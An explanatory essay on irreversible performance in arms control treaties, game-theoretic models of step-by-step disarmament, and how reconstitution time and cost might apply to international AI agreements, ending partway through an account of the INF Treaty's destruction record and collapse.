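# Irreversible early steps in security treaties and AI agreements, and what remains after a state leaves

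## What an irreversible step is, and why exit does not undo it

Governments that sign an arms control treaty usually agree to destroy some of their weapons and not to build more. A government that withdraws is no longer bound by its promise not to build, but the weapons it destroyed are still gone, and replacing them takes money and time. The United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, and those missiles stayed destroyed when the treaty collapsed in 2019.

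Cutting up the missile is an example of irreversible performance, meaning an act that is done under a treaty but has an effect that does not depend on the treaty staying in force. The promise is a continuing obligation, which binds a state only while it remains a party. The difference matters to people drafting agreements that a party may later leave, which now include international agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI). They can front-load the irreversible performance, scheduling it for the first months or years so that it is finished before any party has a reason to leave. How much this helps depends mostly on how long the destroyed thing takes to replace.

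### Leaving a treaty

Most arms control treaties allow exit on similar terms. Article X of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The NPT requires three months' notice, the INF Treaty required six, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve. The state remains bound until the notice period ends, after which it may lawfully build what it had promised not to build.

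Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that ends or withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it, but the legal situations that the parties created by carrying it out remain. The physical results are at least as hard to undo. In 1993 Russia agreed to dilute 500 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium and sell the product to the United States as reactor fuel. If Russia had withdrawn halfway through, the uranium it had already diluted and shipped would have remained diluted and in American possession.

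Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, cite an argument by Joseph Rodgers and Heather Williams that a withdrawal clause inherently makes the steps taken under an agreement reversible. This is correct for continuing obligations but needs qualifying for a destroyed missile, because a state that withdraws is permitted to rebuild the missile but may not be able to for years.

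Lawyers can also try to write obligations that continue after a state leaves a treaty. An international commission on disarmament proposed that, under a future treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons, inspection agreements should stay in force when a state withdraws. Inspectors would keep their legal right of entry, but a government that is willing to leave the treaty may also be willing to keep them out, so this kind of irreversibility still depends on compliance.

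### Irreversibility as time and cost

The word "irreversibility" does not appear in the NPT, according to a working paper for the NPT Review Conference. It first appeared in one of the conference's agreed final documents in 2000, as the fifth of thirteen "practical steps" towards disarmament, and states have never settled on a definition. The dictionary sense, something that nobody can undo, does not fit disarmament. According to a background paper for a meeting at Wilton Park (2023), the British conference centre, it is hard to imagine a state for which rebuilding a weapons programme would be impossible.

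Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo therefore proposed a different meaning of irreversibility in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2011), a study written for VERTIC, a London research centre on treaty verification, and commissioned by the Swiss government. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, they asked how costly and difficult it would be for a state to reverse its disarmament, rather than whether it could. In 2018 the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of governments and experts, listed the time required as a separate criterion and added the likelihood that others would notice. The resulting working measure is reconstitution time and cost, meaning how long it takes and how much it costs a state to regain a capability it gave up.

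Detection belongs in the list because delay only helps the other parties if they know that rebuilding has begun. A state that gives three months' notice and then needs five years to rebuild has given its rivals more than five years to respond. If it starts rebuilding in secret four years before it gives notice, most of that time is lost. Cliff and colleagues insist on keeping verification and irreversibility apart because inspectors can report a violation, and the fear of a report may deter one, but inspection does not make rebuilding harder.

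The study arranges five end states of disarmament along a scale. Most of the scale depends on fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains a nuclear explosion. A warhead holds this material in a shaped core called a pit. States obtain the material by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium.

| Level | What the state does, in addition to the level before | What it still has |
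|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes all its warheads apart and stops making fissile material for weapons | Intact pits, ready for new warheads |
| 2 | Destroys the pits | Other stocks of highly enriched uranium and plutonium |
| 3 | Destroys those stocks and accepts monitoring of all its nuclear facilities | Enrichment and reprocessing plants |
| 4 | Eliminates those plants, civilian ones included | Reactors and other civilian facilities |
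| 5 | Eliminates all nuclear facilities | Knowledge |

The levels describe where a state ends up, and it need not reach them in order. Cliff and colleagues argue for front-loading, which means doing some of the later items early. Their basic argument concerns a state that gives up its last weapon and changes its mind a year later, perhaps under a new leader. If it had left its fissile material and its plants until the end, it would hardly have begun to destroy them, and it could rearm quickly. If it had closed the plants years before and run down the stocks as it dismantled the warheads, it could no longer rearm quickly.

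This argument is based on how weapons are made and has little historical evidence behind it. No established nuclear power has disarmed. Cliff and colleagues looked for precedents and found only weak ones. When they wrote, no treaty between the United States and Russia had required either country to dismantle any warheads, and the disablement work at North Korea's Yongbyon site was meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

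### Whether the word is honest

The 2018 partnership paper also distinguished "adequate" from "total" irreversibility. Total irreversibility would be a permanent and absolute guarantee, which nobody can give. Adequate irreversibility is a level the parties judge sufficient and can raise step by step.

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction" in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* (2024). He argues that people once built nuclear weapons from nothing, and that doing so again would be far easier because everyone now knows it can be done and many understand the basics. Since irreversibility is impossible, he adds, no one can have a duty to achieve it. He accepts that it is useful to ask how long rearmament would take and what it would cost, but the answers are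 matters of degree, and he thinks the word "irreversible" discourages answers of that kind.

The specialists Ford criticises had mostly accepted already that disarmament can be reversed. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, published a year before Ford spoke, Ritchie (2023) accepts that a disarmed state will probably succeed in rearming if it makes this a national priority, whatever the time and cost. He treats irreversibility as an unattainable ideal that sets a direction for policy. Mayhew and colleagues also assume that no disarmament is truly irreversible on purely technical grounds, and then estimate how long it would take to undo each of nine steps. The best answer to Ford is that such estimates vary so widely that no defence ministry would plan for the shortest and the longest in the same way. Cliff and colleagues estimate that a state that has only taken its warheads off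 its missiles and stored them can put them back within hours or days. Mayhew and colleagues estimate that a state that has destroyed every enrichment and reprocessing plant would need five to ten years, perhaps longer, to produce a few dozen weapons.

Ritchie's own contribution is to explain how a weapons programme breaks down. He describes it as a large system of people, institutions and machines that lasts only if somebody keeps funding it, recruiting for it and modernising its sites. Unmaking it means breaking the links between four elements: materials, skills, institutions, and the shared beliefs that make the weapons seem necessary. If the elements survive separately, somebody can reconnect them, a condition that Ritchie, following the sociologist Zahar Koretsky, calls weak decline. Strong decline occurs when the materials are gone and the people who had the skills have retired or died.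 His main example is the United States in the 1990s. After the Cold War, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, nuclear careers in the armed services declined, and the laboratories began to lose expertise. No one had ordered disarmament, and the US government eventually intervened to stop the decline.

Ford discusses the same episode and complains that reviving the American production complex is "difficult, slow, and expensive". He is warning about what irreversibility does to deterrence, but his complaint is also evidence, from a critic of irreversibility, that a state can give up capacity and then struggle for years to get it back.

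Ford's other objection, that some reversibility makes disarmament easier to start, is harder to answer. The United States kept a reserve of retired warheads intact after the Cold War as insurance, and without it, he thinks, Washington would have cut its deployed arsenal more slowly and stopped sooner. The 2018 partnership paper contains a similar worry, that a state which sees no way back from a step may refuse to take it. In the 1980s, Jonathan Schell went further and proposed that disarmed states should keep the means to rebuild, so that each would deter the others from rebuilding. Against this, the US National Academy of Sciences warned that permitted weapons work would make cheating easier to hide, and that states ready to rearm might race to do so in a crisis. This makes front-loading difficult, because the longer a step takes to undo, the more it protects the parties who stay, but the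 more reluctant a cautious government will be to take it in the first year.

### Four things a state can give up

A treaty can target finished items, the materials that go into them, the plants that produce them, or the knowledge of how to make them. Reconstitution time differs a good deal among these. The figures below are estimates by Mayhew and colleagues, who generally count a state as rearmed once it has produced ten or more weapons. They are expert judgements about technical work, and no country has tested them.

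Finished items are the easiest to count and often the quickest to replace. If a state destroys its pits but keeps the factory that made them, it can produce an appreciable number again in months to a year. Without the factory, the estimate is several years. Elimination, which physically destroys an item by an agreed procedure, generally takes longer to undo than conversion, which alters the item so that it no longer counts under the treaty but stays in use for another purpose.

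Dismantling a single warhead may take technicians weeks, which is a separate problem for anyone who wants early results. Cliff and colleagues describe a faster method called pit-stuffing, which the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn has promoted. Modern pits are hollow, with a narrow tube leading in. If technicians fill the hollow with steel wire through the tube, the surrounding explosives can no longer compress the pit and the weapon cannot go off. To repair it, the owner has to dismantle the warhead, cut the pit open and remanufacture it. Bunn thinks a state could in principle disable thousands of warheads this way in a few weeks, but he wants further trials to confirm that nobody could pull the wire back out.

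Disposing of the fissile material adds at least two to five years. Uranium is fairly simple to dispose of, because a state can blend it down to a grade that can't be used in weapons unless it is enriched again. No method is as simple for plutonium. In 2000 the United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of it, but the programme ended inconclusively after long disputes over the method.

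Closing the military plants that make fissile material adds about five years to the time a state would need to rearm, or less if it keeps a civilian nuclear industry, but only if its stocks of the material are gone too. Cliff and colleagues point out that a state with plenty of stored plutonium loses little by demolishing the plant that made it. An agreement that requires states to demolish plants first and give up their stockpiles later may therefore look drastic but achieve almost nothing in its early years.

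No treaty can destroy knowledge, at least while the people who have it are alive, but some of it does fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi found that making weapon components depends on tacit skill, which machinists learn on the job and cannot get from a manual. If a generation of machinists dies without training successors, the next has to reinvent the craft. How long this would delay a new weapons program is uncertain. Mayhew and colleagues note that the basic science is decades old, and that the Manhattan Project produced the first bombs in about four years with almost no existing nuclear infrastructure. That was a wartime effort for a handful of weapons, but it suggests that a determined government could rebuild faster than some of the longer estimates.

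### The equivalents in AI

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well. When training stops, the weights are fixed, and anyone who has the file containing them can copy it. Training the largest models takes thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for this arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100. These chips run together in data centres, which supply power and cooling. Analysts often state a data centre's capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would do the same work. They measure the computation that went into a model in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation.

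The fourfold division carries over only roughly to AI. Weights are the finished item, but unlike a missile, they can be copied onto a memory stick. The closest equivalent to plutonium is the accelerator, which is expensive and countable, but accelerators are also part of the plant, along with data centres and chip factories. Knowledge includes training methods, which keep improving and let developers reach a given capability with less computation. A state that deletes a model's weights but keeps its accelerators and engineers can therefore train a replacement, probably for less than the original cost.

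## What formal models say about giving up capability step by step

Two rival states may both want to give up a weapon but be unable to do so. If one destroys its stock first, the other can keep its own and gain an advantage. Each can foresee this, so neither begins. Game theorists call this a commitment problem, because both states would gain from a promise to disarm but neither can make its promise believable. Agreeing to destroy everything on the same day does not help, since either state can still keep its weapons when that day comes.

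The usual model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), no one-sided commitment in this game leads to mutual cooperation, because a player who knows that the other must cooperate gains most by defecting. Real disarmament therefore tends to go in stages, and two pairs of theorists have worked out when stages solve the problem and how big each stage can be.

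### Why destruction has to be gradual

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, study two players who can increase their cooperation but never reduce it. Disarmament is one of their examples, with cooperation measured by how much weaponry a state has destroyed so far. In every round, both players choose their levels at the same time. A higher level lowers the payoff of the player who chooses it and raises the other's. Both players see all past choices, the game has no last round, and a payoff next round counts for a fraction d (the discount factor) of the same payoff now. A schedule of cooperation levels is an equilibrium if neither player would gain by departing from it, and Lockwood and Thomas allow only threats that a player would carry out.

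When states destroy capability permanently, each is protected because the other can't undo the steps it has already taken, but neither can punish cheating by undoing its own. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players deter cheating by threatening to stop cooperating altogether. If destruction is permanent, a state can only threaten not to destroy any more.

A plan to destroy everything in the first round therefore fails, because a state that holds back has no later rounds to lose. The economist Thomas Schelling made roughly this point in 1960. Lockwood and Thomas prove the stronger result that destruction, once started, can never finish. If there were a last step, a state that skipped it would keep some weapons and lose nothing, so both states would skip it. The step before would then be the last, and both would skip that too, and so on back to the beginning.

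### A worked example

Suppose two states hold 10 identical units each. A unit is worth c = 1 a round to the state that keeps it, and each unit the rival scraps is worth b = 2 a round, because it removes a threat. The discount factor is d = 0.9, so a benefit of 1 in every round from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. If both states could scrap everything at once, each would gain 20 a round and give up 10, a net gain worth 100 today.

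If a state reneges, it keeps the units it was due to scrap in that round, and all further scrapping ends. Say it was due to scrap s units. Reneging saves it 10s. What it loses is the net gain from all the later rounds, in which each unit scrapped on both sides would have brought it 20 and cost it 10, with a discount for the wait. If every step is a fixed fraction r of the one before, the later steps have a discounted total of s × dr/(1 − dr). The state carries on only if

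c ≤ (b − c) × dr/(1 − dr), which simplifies to r ≥ c/(bd).

With these numbers, r must be at least 1/(2 × 0.9), or about 0.56, and the fastest schedule uses that minimum. A smaller r would put more of the scrapping into the first round, but the scrapping left for later rounds would be too little to keep the states from leaving.

| Round | Each state scraps | Total scrapped | Still held |
|---|---|---|---|
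| 1 | 4.44 | 4.44 | 5.56 |
| 2 | 2.47 | 6.91 | 3.09 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 8.29 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 9.47 | 0.53 |

In round 1, a state that reneges saves 4.44 units worth 10 each, or 44.4. The later rounds are also worth 44.4 to it, so it is just willing to continue. The same balance holds in every round. Lockwood and Thomas show that among schedules that treat both states alike, no other equilibrium has more scrapped at any point. Under this gradual schedule, each state gains about 11 less than the 100 it would have gained from scrapping everything at once.

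This is a qualified argument for front-loading. The largest step comes first, and each state has scrapped more than four fifths of its stock after three rounds. But even if the states were perfectly patient, r could not fall below c/b, so neither would scrap more than half its stock in round 1. Less patient states disarm more slowly. At d = 0.6 the first step shrinks to 1.7 units, and at d = 0.5 or below neither state scraps anything.

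In this model, the speed of disarmament depends mostly on how fast each side can confirm that the other has done its share. If a round lasts a year, the states need three years to scrap 8.3 units each. If they can check on each other monthly and have the same patience over a year as before, d for a single month is about 0.99, and each can scrap 8.7 units in three months.

Gradual cooperation can start with small steps rather than the largest ones. Chisik (1998) models trade agreements in which firms specialise and build capacity to serve a partner's market. Those investments are hard to undo, and a breakdown does more damage as they accumulate, so cooperation starts slowly and deepens. A disarmament agreement might follow this pattern if states stayed in it because of something that grew over time, such as trade that depended on their staying.

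### When the process stops short

In the example every unit is worth the same, so the two stocks shrink towards zero. A state's last few missiles are probably worth more to it than its first few. When costs rise smoothly like this, Lockwood and Thomas find that destruction levels off before the point that would be best for both states, however patient they are. Close to that point, one more joint step brings almost no net gain, but a state that skips it still saves the full cost. Destruction levels off where the cost of scrapping a little more, divided by the benefit of the rival's matching step, equals the discount factor d, which is always less than 1. At the best point for both, the ratio is 1. In one of their cases the best level is 1 and the process levels off at d, so states with a discount factor of 0.9 get 90 per cent of the way. The shortfall shrinks towards nothing as d approaches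 1.

A footnote in the paper is less encouraging about abolishing a weapon completely. If much of the benefit arrives only when the last unit is gone, even very patient players never receive that part, because they never take the final step. In the footnote's example, such players end up with an average payoff of 0.5, where completion would have given them 1.5.

### Taking turns to remove options

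Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, model disarmament as giving up options rather than reducing a quantity. Two players take turns permanently removing some of their own possible actions. When one declines to remove any more, they play the remaining game. Their opening example adds a third action, called Painful, to a Prisoner's Dilemma. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

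| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column plays Painful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0.1, 0 |
| Row defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Row plays Painful | 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

At the start, both players defect and get 1 each. Row then gives up the option to defect. Column still prefers to defect, but Row's best reply to that is now the action called Painful, which leaves Column with only 0.5. If Column also gives up the option to defect, both players do best by cooperating, and each gets 3. Column therefore gives it up too, and Row, expecting this, is willing to go first.

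Without Painful, the sequence fails. If Row gives up defecting in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, Column can get 4 by defecting but only 3 by cooperating. So a player can safely disarm first if it keeps some other way to make the rival's refusal unprofitable.

Deng and Conitzer test whether a sequence of removals works by using each player's security level, which is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the other does. The sequence works if, at every turn, the player due to move cannot guarantee itself more by stopping than it would get at the end. Checking a proposed sequence is easy, but Deng and Conitzer prove that deciding whether removals can lead to a given outcome is NP-complete, even with a limit of three rounds. No known method solves every problem in this class quickly, and the search can become enormous as the number of options grows. Because this result concerns the worst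 case, negotiators with a few dozen options could probably still search them by computer, but the result gives them little reason to expect a general formula for the right order.

The result is much more favourable when players can give up options by degrees. Each player lowers a cap on how often it may use an action, which Deng and Conitzer suggest reading as the share of its resources it can devote to that action. They prove a version of a folk theorem from game theory. If the game can produce an outcome that gives both players more than their security levels, some sequence of reductions gives each player at least as much as that outcome does. Players can also come close to that outcome in a reasonable number of rounds.

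Even the plain Prisoner's Dilemma now has a solution, provided neither player knows which step will be the last. In the paper's version, the process may end at random after each step. If the chance of ending is 10 per cent, each new cap has to be at least 37 per cent of the old one. This resembles the scrapping example, where each state keeps 56 per cent of its stock in each round. The two models have little else in common, so their similar results give some reason to trust the finding that disarmament needs many steps, with no known last step.

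But the folk theorem makes the generous assumption that if one player stops disarming, the other will respond in whatever way hurts the first player most, even at its own expense. Lockwood and Thomas do not rely on such threats, and a government probably shouldn't either. Real disarmament also removes resources, such as a type of missile, and a single missile may be part of many plans. Deng and Conitzer (2018) reworked the model with resources in place of actions. They found that the search is still hard when resources must be given up whole, and that a folk theorem still holds when they can be given up in fractions.

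### Adding the possibility of rebuilding

Both models assume that a removed item cannot be restored. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which builds on Deng and Conitzer's work, explicitly assumes that the players go on to the smaller game if the announcement that created it is credible. For a physical weapon, the announcement is credible after a state leaves the agreement only if rebuilding the weapon is not worthwhile.

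In the scrapping example, once the agreement has collapsed, a state has no further scrapping by its rival to lose, so its decision depends only on whether its own units are worth rebuilding. A unit is worth c/(1 − d) = 10, so the state rebuilds only if that costs less than 10. If the state must pay now and wait five rounds for the unit, the unit is worth only 5.9, and any cost above that is enough to deter rebuilding. Reconstitution time and cost should therefore be assessed together, since more of one can make up for less of the other.

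The weak point is that c can change. States tend to leave treaties when they feel less secure, which is also when weapons are worth more to them. If c doubles in a crisis, the threshold rises from 10 to 20, and a state that would not rebuild a unit for 15 in quiet times will rebuild it in the crisis. The cost of rebuilding can change too, and for AI models it falls as training methods improve.

*Welfare Diplomacy* (2023) describes a similar difficulty in a game based on the board game Diplomacy, where players earn welfare points by disbanding their military units. If everyone waits until the last winter to disband, no one has time to rebuild and attack, but the points come only at the end. Disbanding earlier earns more points but gives a cheat time to rebuild and seize undefended territory, so the other players must be able to punish the cheat together.

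Easy rebuilding can also help both players. In the working-paper version of their study, Lockwood and Thomas (1999) let each player take back a fixed percentage of its cooperation every round. This makes cheating more profitable, but it also makes punishment harsher, because the victim can rearm too. A small amount of reversibility leaves both players better off. In the linear case, which includes the scrapping example, more reversibility is better still, and it lets the players reach full cooperation in a limited number of rounds.

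Suppose the states could restore scrapped units instantly and for free, and agreed to scrap all 10 in round 1. A state that reneged would gain 10 in that round, but its rival would then rearm, and the state would lose 90 from the end of cooperation. Both would therefore comply at once, without needing a schedule. But if the agreement ended ten years later, nothing would remain of it. Irreversible steps take longer to agree on but leave more behind, so the choice between reversible and irreversible steps depends on how likely the parties think a breakdown is.

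### Inspections that reveal too much

The models so far assume that each state can see what the other destroys. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider what happens when allowing inspections carries a military risk. In their model, one state may arm in secret while the other watches for signs of it. The first state chooses whether to admit inspectors. If it does, cheating is more likely to be detected, but the inspectors may also learn where its bases are weak or how to attack them, which would put it at a disadvantage in a war.

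A deal requires monitoring that meets two conditions. It must make detection likely enough that the gains from a peaceful settlement outweigh the temptation to arm in secret. It must also reveal so little else that the inspecting side is not tempted to break the deal and use what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both conditions, so the two states arm even though both would prefer not to. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

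Their historical evidence comes from three arms races that account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only the building of capital ships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered arms that each superpower could monitor by itself.

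This suggests that the later rounds of a step-by-step schedule are the hardest to verify. Inspectors can watch a state cut up 4.44 declared units without learning much about the rest of its forces. To be sure that it has no undeclared units, they need access to many other places. Hidden stocks also matter more as declared stocks shrink. After round 4 each state in the example should hold 0.95 units, so one hidden unit would more than double its arsenal. Neither Lockwood and Thomas nor Deng and Conitzer allow for hidden stocks.

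Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states may want to restrain military competition over a technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. In the scrapping example, each unit has only one use and one value, so the example fits missiles better than computer chips.

### Agreements that states can reverse

*The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023) describes a tension similar to Coe and Vaynman's. Governments want an arms control agreement to last, but they also want to be able to leave it because they do not know how dangerous the world will become. They ask for withdrawal clauses and expiry dates, and legislatures may refuse to approve a treaty without them. In the paper's comparison of six arms control and disarmament arrangements, the more flexible ones lasted longer.

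That conclusion seems weaker than the account of why states want flexibility. Withdrawal clauses are too common to explain why some treaties outlast others. Of the six arrangements, the article describes only the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as both in force and fairly successful. That convention has no formal verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it for years by running an offensive weapons programme, so an agreement can evidently survive without restraining everyone in it. The comparison also measures how long each agreement lasted, not how much of what it destroyed was still gone afterwards.

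One observation in the article does fit the models well. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces interviewed for it, says limits on fissile material succeeded because neither the United States nor Russia needs more plutonium. In terms of the scrapping example, c was close to zero. States will quickly give up a great deal when they no longer much want it, but doing so is poor evidence of what they would do with something they valued.

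Lockwood and Thomas's model excludes this kind of uncertainty because its payoffs never change. Reversibility helps the players in the model by making punishment possible, whereas governments mostly want to be able to reverse a step in case circumstances change.

### Unequal states and changing governments

Lockwood and Thomas also assume that the two players are identical, a restriction they acknowledge, so their results don't show how a state with 5,000 warheads and a state with 500 should share out the first round. If both gave up the same number, the smaller state would be disarmed long before the larger one, while equal percentage cuts would leave the larger state with ten times as many warheads throughout. Deng and Conitzer allow unequal payoffs but assume that both sides know them exactly.

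All these models also treat a state as a single player with fixed preferences. Coe and Vaynman think domestic opposition to arms control results largely from the trade-off they describe, since hawks object when monitoring is too weak to deter cheating. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make an agreement possible where there was none before.

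Political change can also end an agreement, and the scrapping example shows roughly how that affects the schedule. Suppose that before each new round there is a one in five chance that political change in either state stops all further scrapping by both. Future steps are then worth less to each state, because they may never happen. The minimum r rises from 0.56 to 0.69, and the first step falls from 4.4 units to 3.1. After two rounds each state has scrapped 5.2 units instead of 6.9. A likely exit is the best reason to front-load, but it also reduces how much the parties will agree to do early. Shorter rounds would recover some of the loss, since fewer governments would change between steps.

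## Missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty and what was built after it ended

The INF Treaty is the best available test of front-loading, because the parties completed all the destruction it required within three years and neither left for another 28 years. It banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Rockets launch ballistic missiles into a high arc, while cruise missiles fly under power like small aircraft.

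In the 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing older weapons aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads. NATO decided in 1979 both to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer talks. The State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* reproduces the data the two sides exchanged when they signed. On 1 November 1987 the Soviet Union had 857 deployed missiles of the types the treaty covered and the United States had 429. Both had hundreds more in storage.

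### What the two sides destroyed

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. It gave the parties 18 months to destroy missiles with ranges up to 1,000 kilometres and three years, until 1 June 1991, to destroy the rest. They met both deadlines. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), the official history of the American inspection agency, counts 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles destroyed, or 2,692 in all.

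| Missile | Owner | Number destroyed | Last one destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-12 | Soviet Union | 718 | July 1989 |
| SS-20 | Soviet Union | 654 | May 1991 |
| SS-23 | Soviet Union | 239 | October 1989 |
| SS-4 | Soviet Union | 149 | May 1990 |
| SSC-X-4 (cruise missile, never deployed) | Soviet Union | 80 | By May 1989 |
| SS-5 | Soviet Union | 6 | August 1989 |
| BGM-109G (cruise missile) | United States | 443 | May 1991 |
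| Pershing II | United States | 234 | May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | United States | 169 | July 1989 |

In Lockwood and Thomas's model of gradual disarmament, the largest step comes first, but the United States made its largest cut last. It destroyed 164 of its 677 Pershing IIs and cruise missiles in the first year, 162 in the second and 351 in the third. If the treaty had collapsed in mid-1990, the United States would still have had more than half of these missiles, and the Soviet Union would have had 200 SS-20s with 600 warheads.

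The negotiators also had to deal with the unequal size of the two arsenals, which the model leaves out. They did this by counting warheads. By the 29th month, each side could have only as many intermediate-range missiles as could carry 200 warheads, which allowed 200 American missiles but only 66 Soviet SS-20s. The Soviet Union therefore had to destroy far more missiles at first, and the two sides began the last few months from roughly equal positions.

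Both sides knew the final date from the start and both finished, although the model also predicts that a known last step will unravel the whole process. The United States destroyed its last cruise missile on 1 May 1991 and its last Pershing II on 6 May, and the Soviet Union blew up its last two SS-20s on 12 May. The most likely explanation is that each side had more at stake than these missiles. The two governments were negotiating START, a larger treaty on long-range weapons, and keeping back a few missiles would have put it at risk. Harahan reports that the START negotiators were studying how the INF inspections went.

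### Destroying a missile, a launcher and a base

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) has a separate procedure for destroying each type of missile so that nobody could restore it. Soviet crews could blow up an SS-20 inside its launch canister or burn its rocket stages. They then had to burn, crush or blow up any remaining fuel, nozzles and casings, and flatten the front section that had held the warheads. American crews cut each cruise missile in half lengthwise and severed its wings and tail.

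Each side could also dispose of up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by firing them in the first six months. The Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s and the United States fired none. To prevent these launches from being used as tests, the protocol barred the owner from collecting any data beyond what it needed for safety.

To destroy a launcher, crews first removed the mechanism that raised the missile upright and cut its parts in two at points other than the joints, so that nobody could bolt them back together. American crews then cut the vehicle's chassis in half. Soviet crews only had to remove the supports and mountings from an SS-20 launcher's chassis and cut at least 78 centimetres off the back, so the Soviet Union kept most of each heavy truck.

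A base counted as eliminated once its owner had removed the missiles and equipment, destroyed the support structures and stopped all related work. For a missile shelter, this meant demolishing the building, digging up or blasting the foundation, and leaving the remains in view of satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited. The owner could still use the site, and could turn it into a base for missiles that the treaty did not cover if it gave 30 days' notice.

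### The inspectors

Neither side could destroy a missile or launcher unless inspectors from the other were present. The inspectors identified and counted the items, looked inside the canisters if they wanted to, watched the destruction, and signed a report with an officer of the host country. The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations. By May 1991 it had carried out more than 400 inspections of all kinds, and the Soviet Union more than 230. American officials had expected the work to need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year.

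Most of the other inspections checked each side's declarations. In the summer of 1988, teams inspected the declared stocks at 130 Soviet sites and 31 American ones. Up to 30 inspectors then lived beside one factory on each side, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and monitored its gates day and night. Each side could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end, or 185 in total. All these rights expired after 13 years, on 31 May 2001. The parties still had their surveillance satellites after that, according to *INF Treaty*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group.

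This system was good at verifying that declarations were correct but weaker at verifying that they were complete. Short-notice teams could visit only the sites on an agreed list, so intelligence services had to find any missiles hidden elsewhere. The treaty also did not bind other countries that had missiles in the same range. The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019) lists six that later destroyed theirs anyway: Germany, Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic in the 1990s, Slovakia in 2000, and Bulgaria, with American funding, in 2002.

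### What the treaty left in place

Before destroying a missile, a state could remove and keep the nuclear warhead device and the guidance parts. The treaty therefore did not reduce either side's fissile material.

Missiles launched from ships, submarines and aircraft also remained legal. This mattered most for cruise missiles, because the same design can often be launched from several kinds of platform. The 443 cruise missiles the United States destroyed were a land-based version of the Tomahawk, and the US Navy kept its own Tomahawks.

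The factories stayed open too. Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20, also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile with a stage that looked much like one of the SS-20's. The treaty specifically allowed this, which is why the American inspectors were at the gates. The Utah plant had made motors for the Pershing II and belonged to a complex that also made motors for two long-range nuclear missiles, the MX and Trident. Engineers in both countries kept building similar machines, so their skills had little chance to fade in the way Ritchie describes.

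### How the treaty ended

In February 2007 Russia's defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told parliament that the loss of the SS-20 had left the country much weaker. Russia also complained that neighbours such as China could build missiles that it could not. In the American view, Russia was already breaking the treaty by then. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* relays the US intelligence account that Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015. Russia seems to have deployed the first of these missiles in December 2016.

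Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2018 that Russia had exploited a gap in the rules, which let a state test a missile intended for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Russia tested the 9M729 this way at well over 500 kilometres, then fired it from a mobile launcher at less than 500. Each kind of test looked legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

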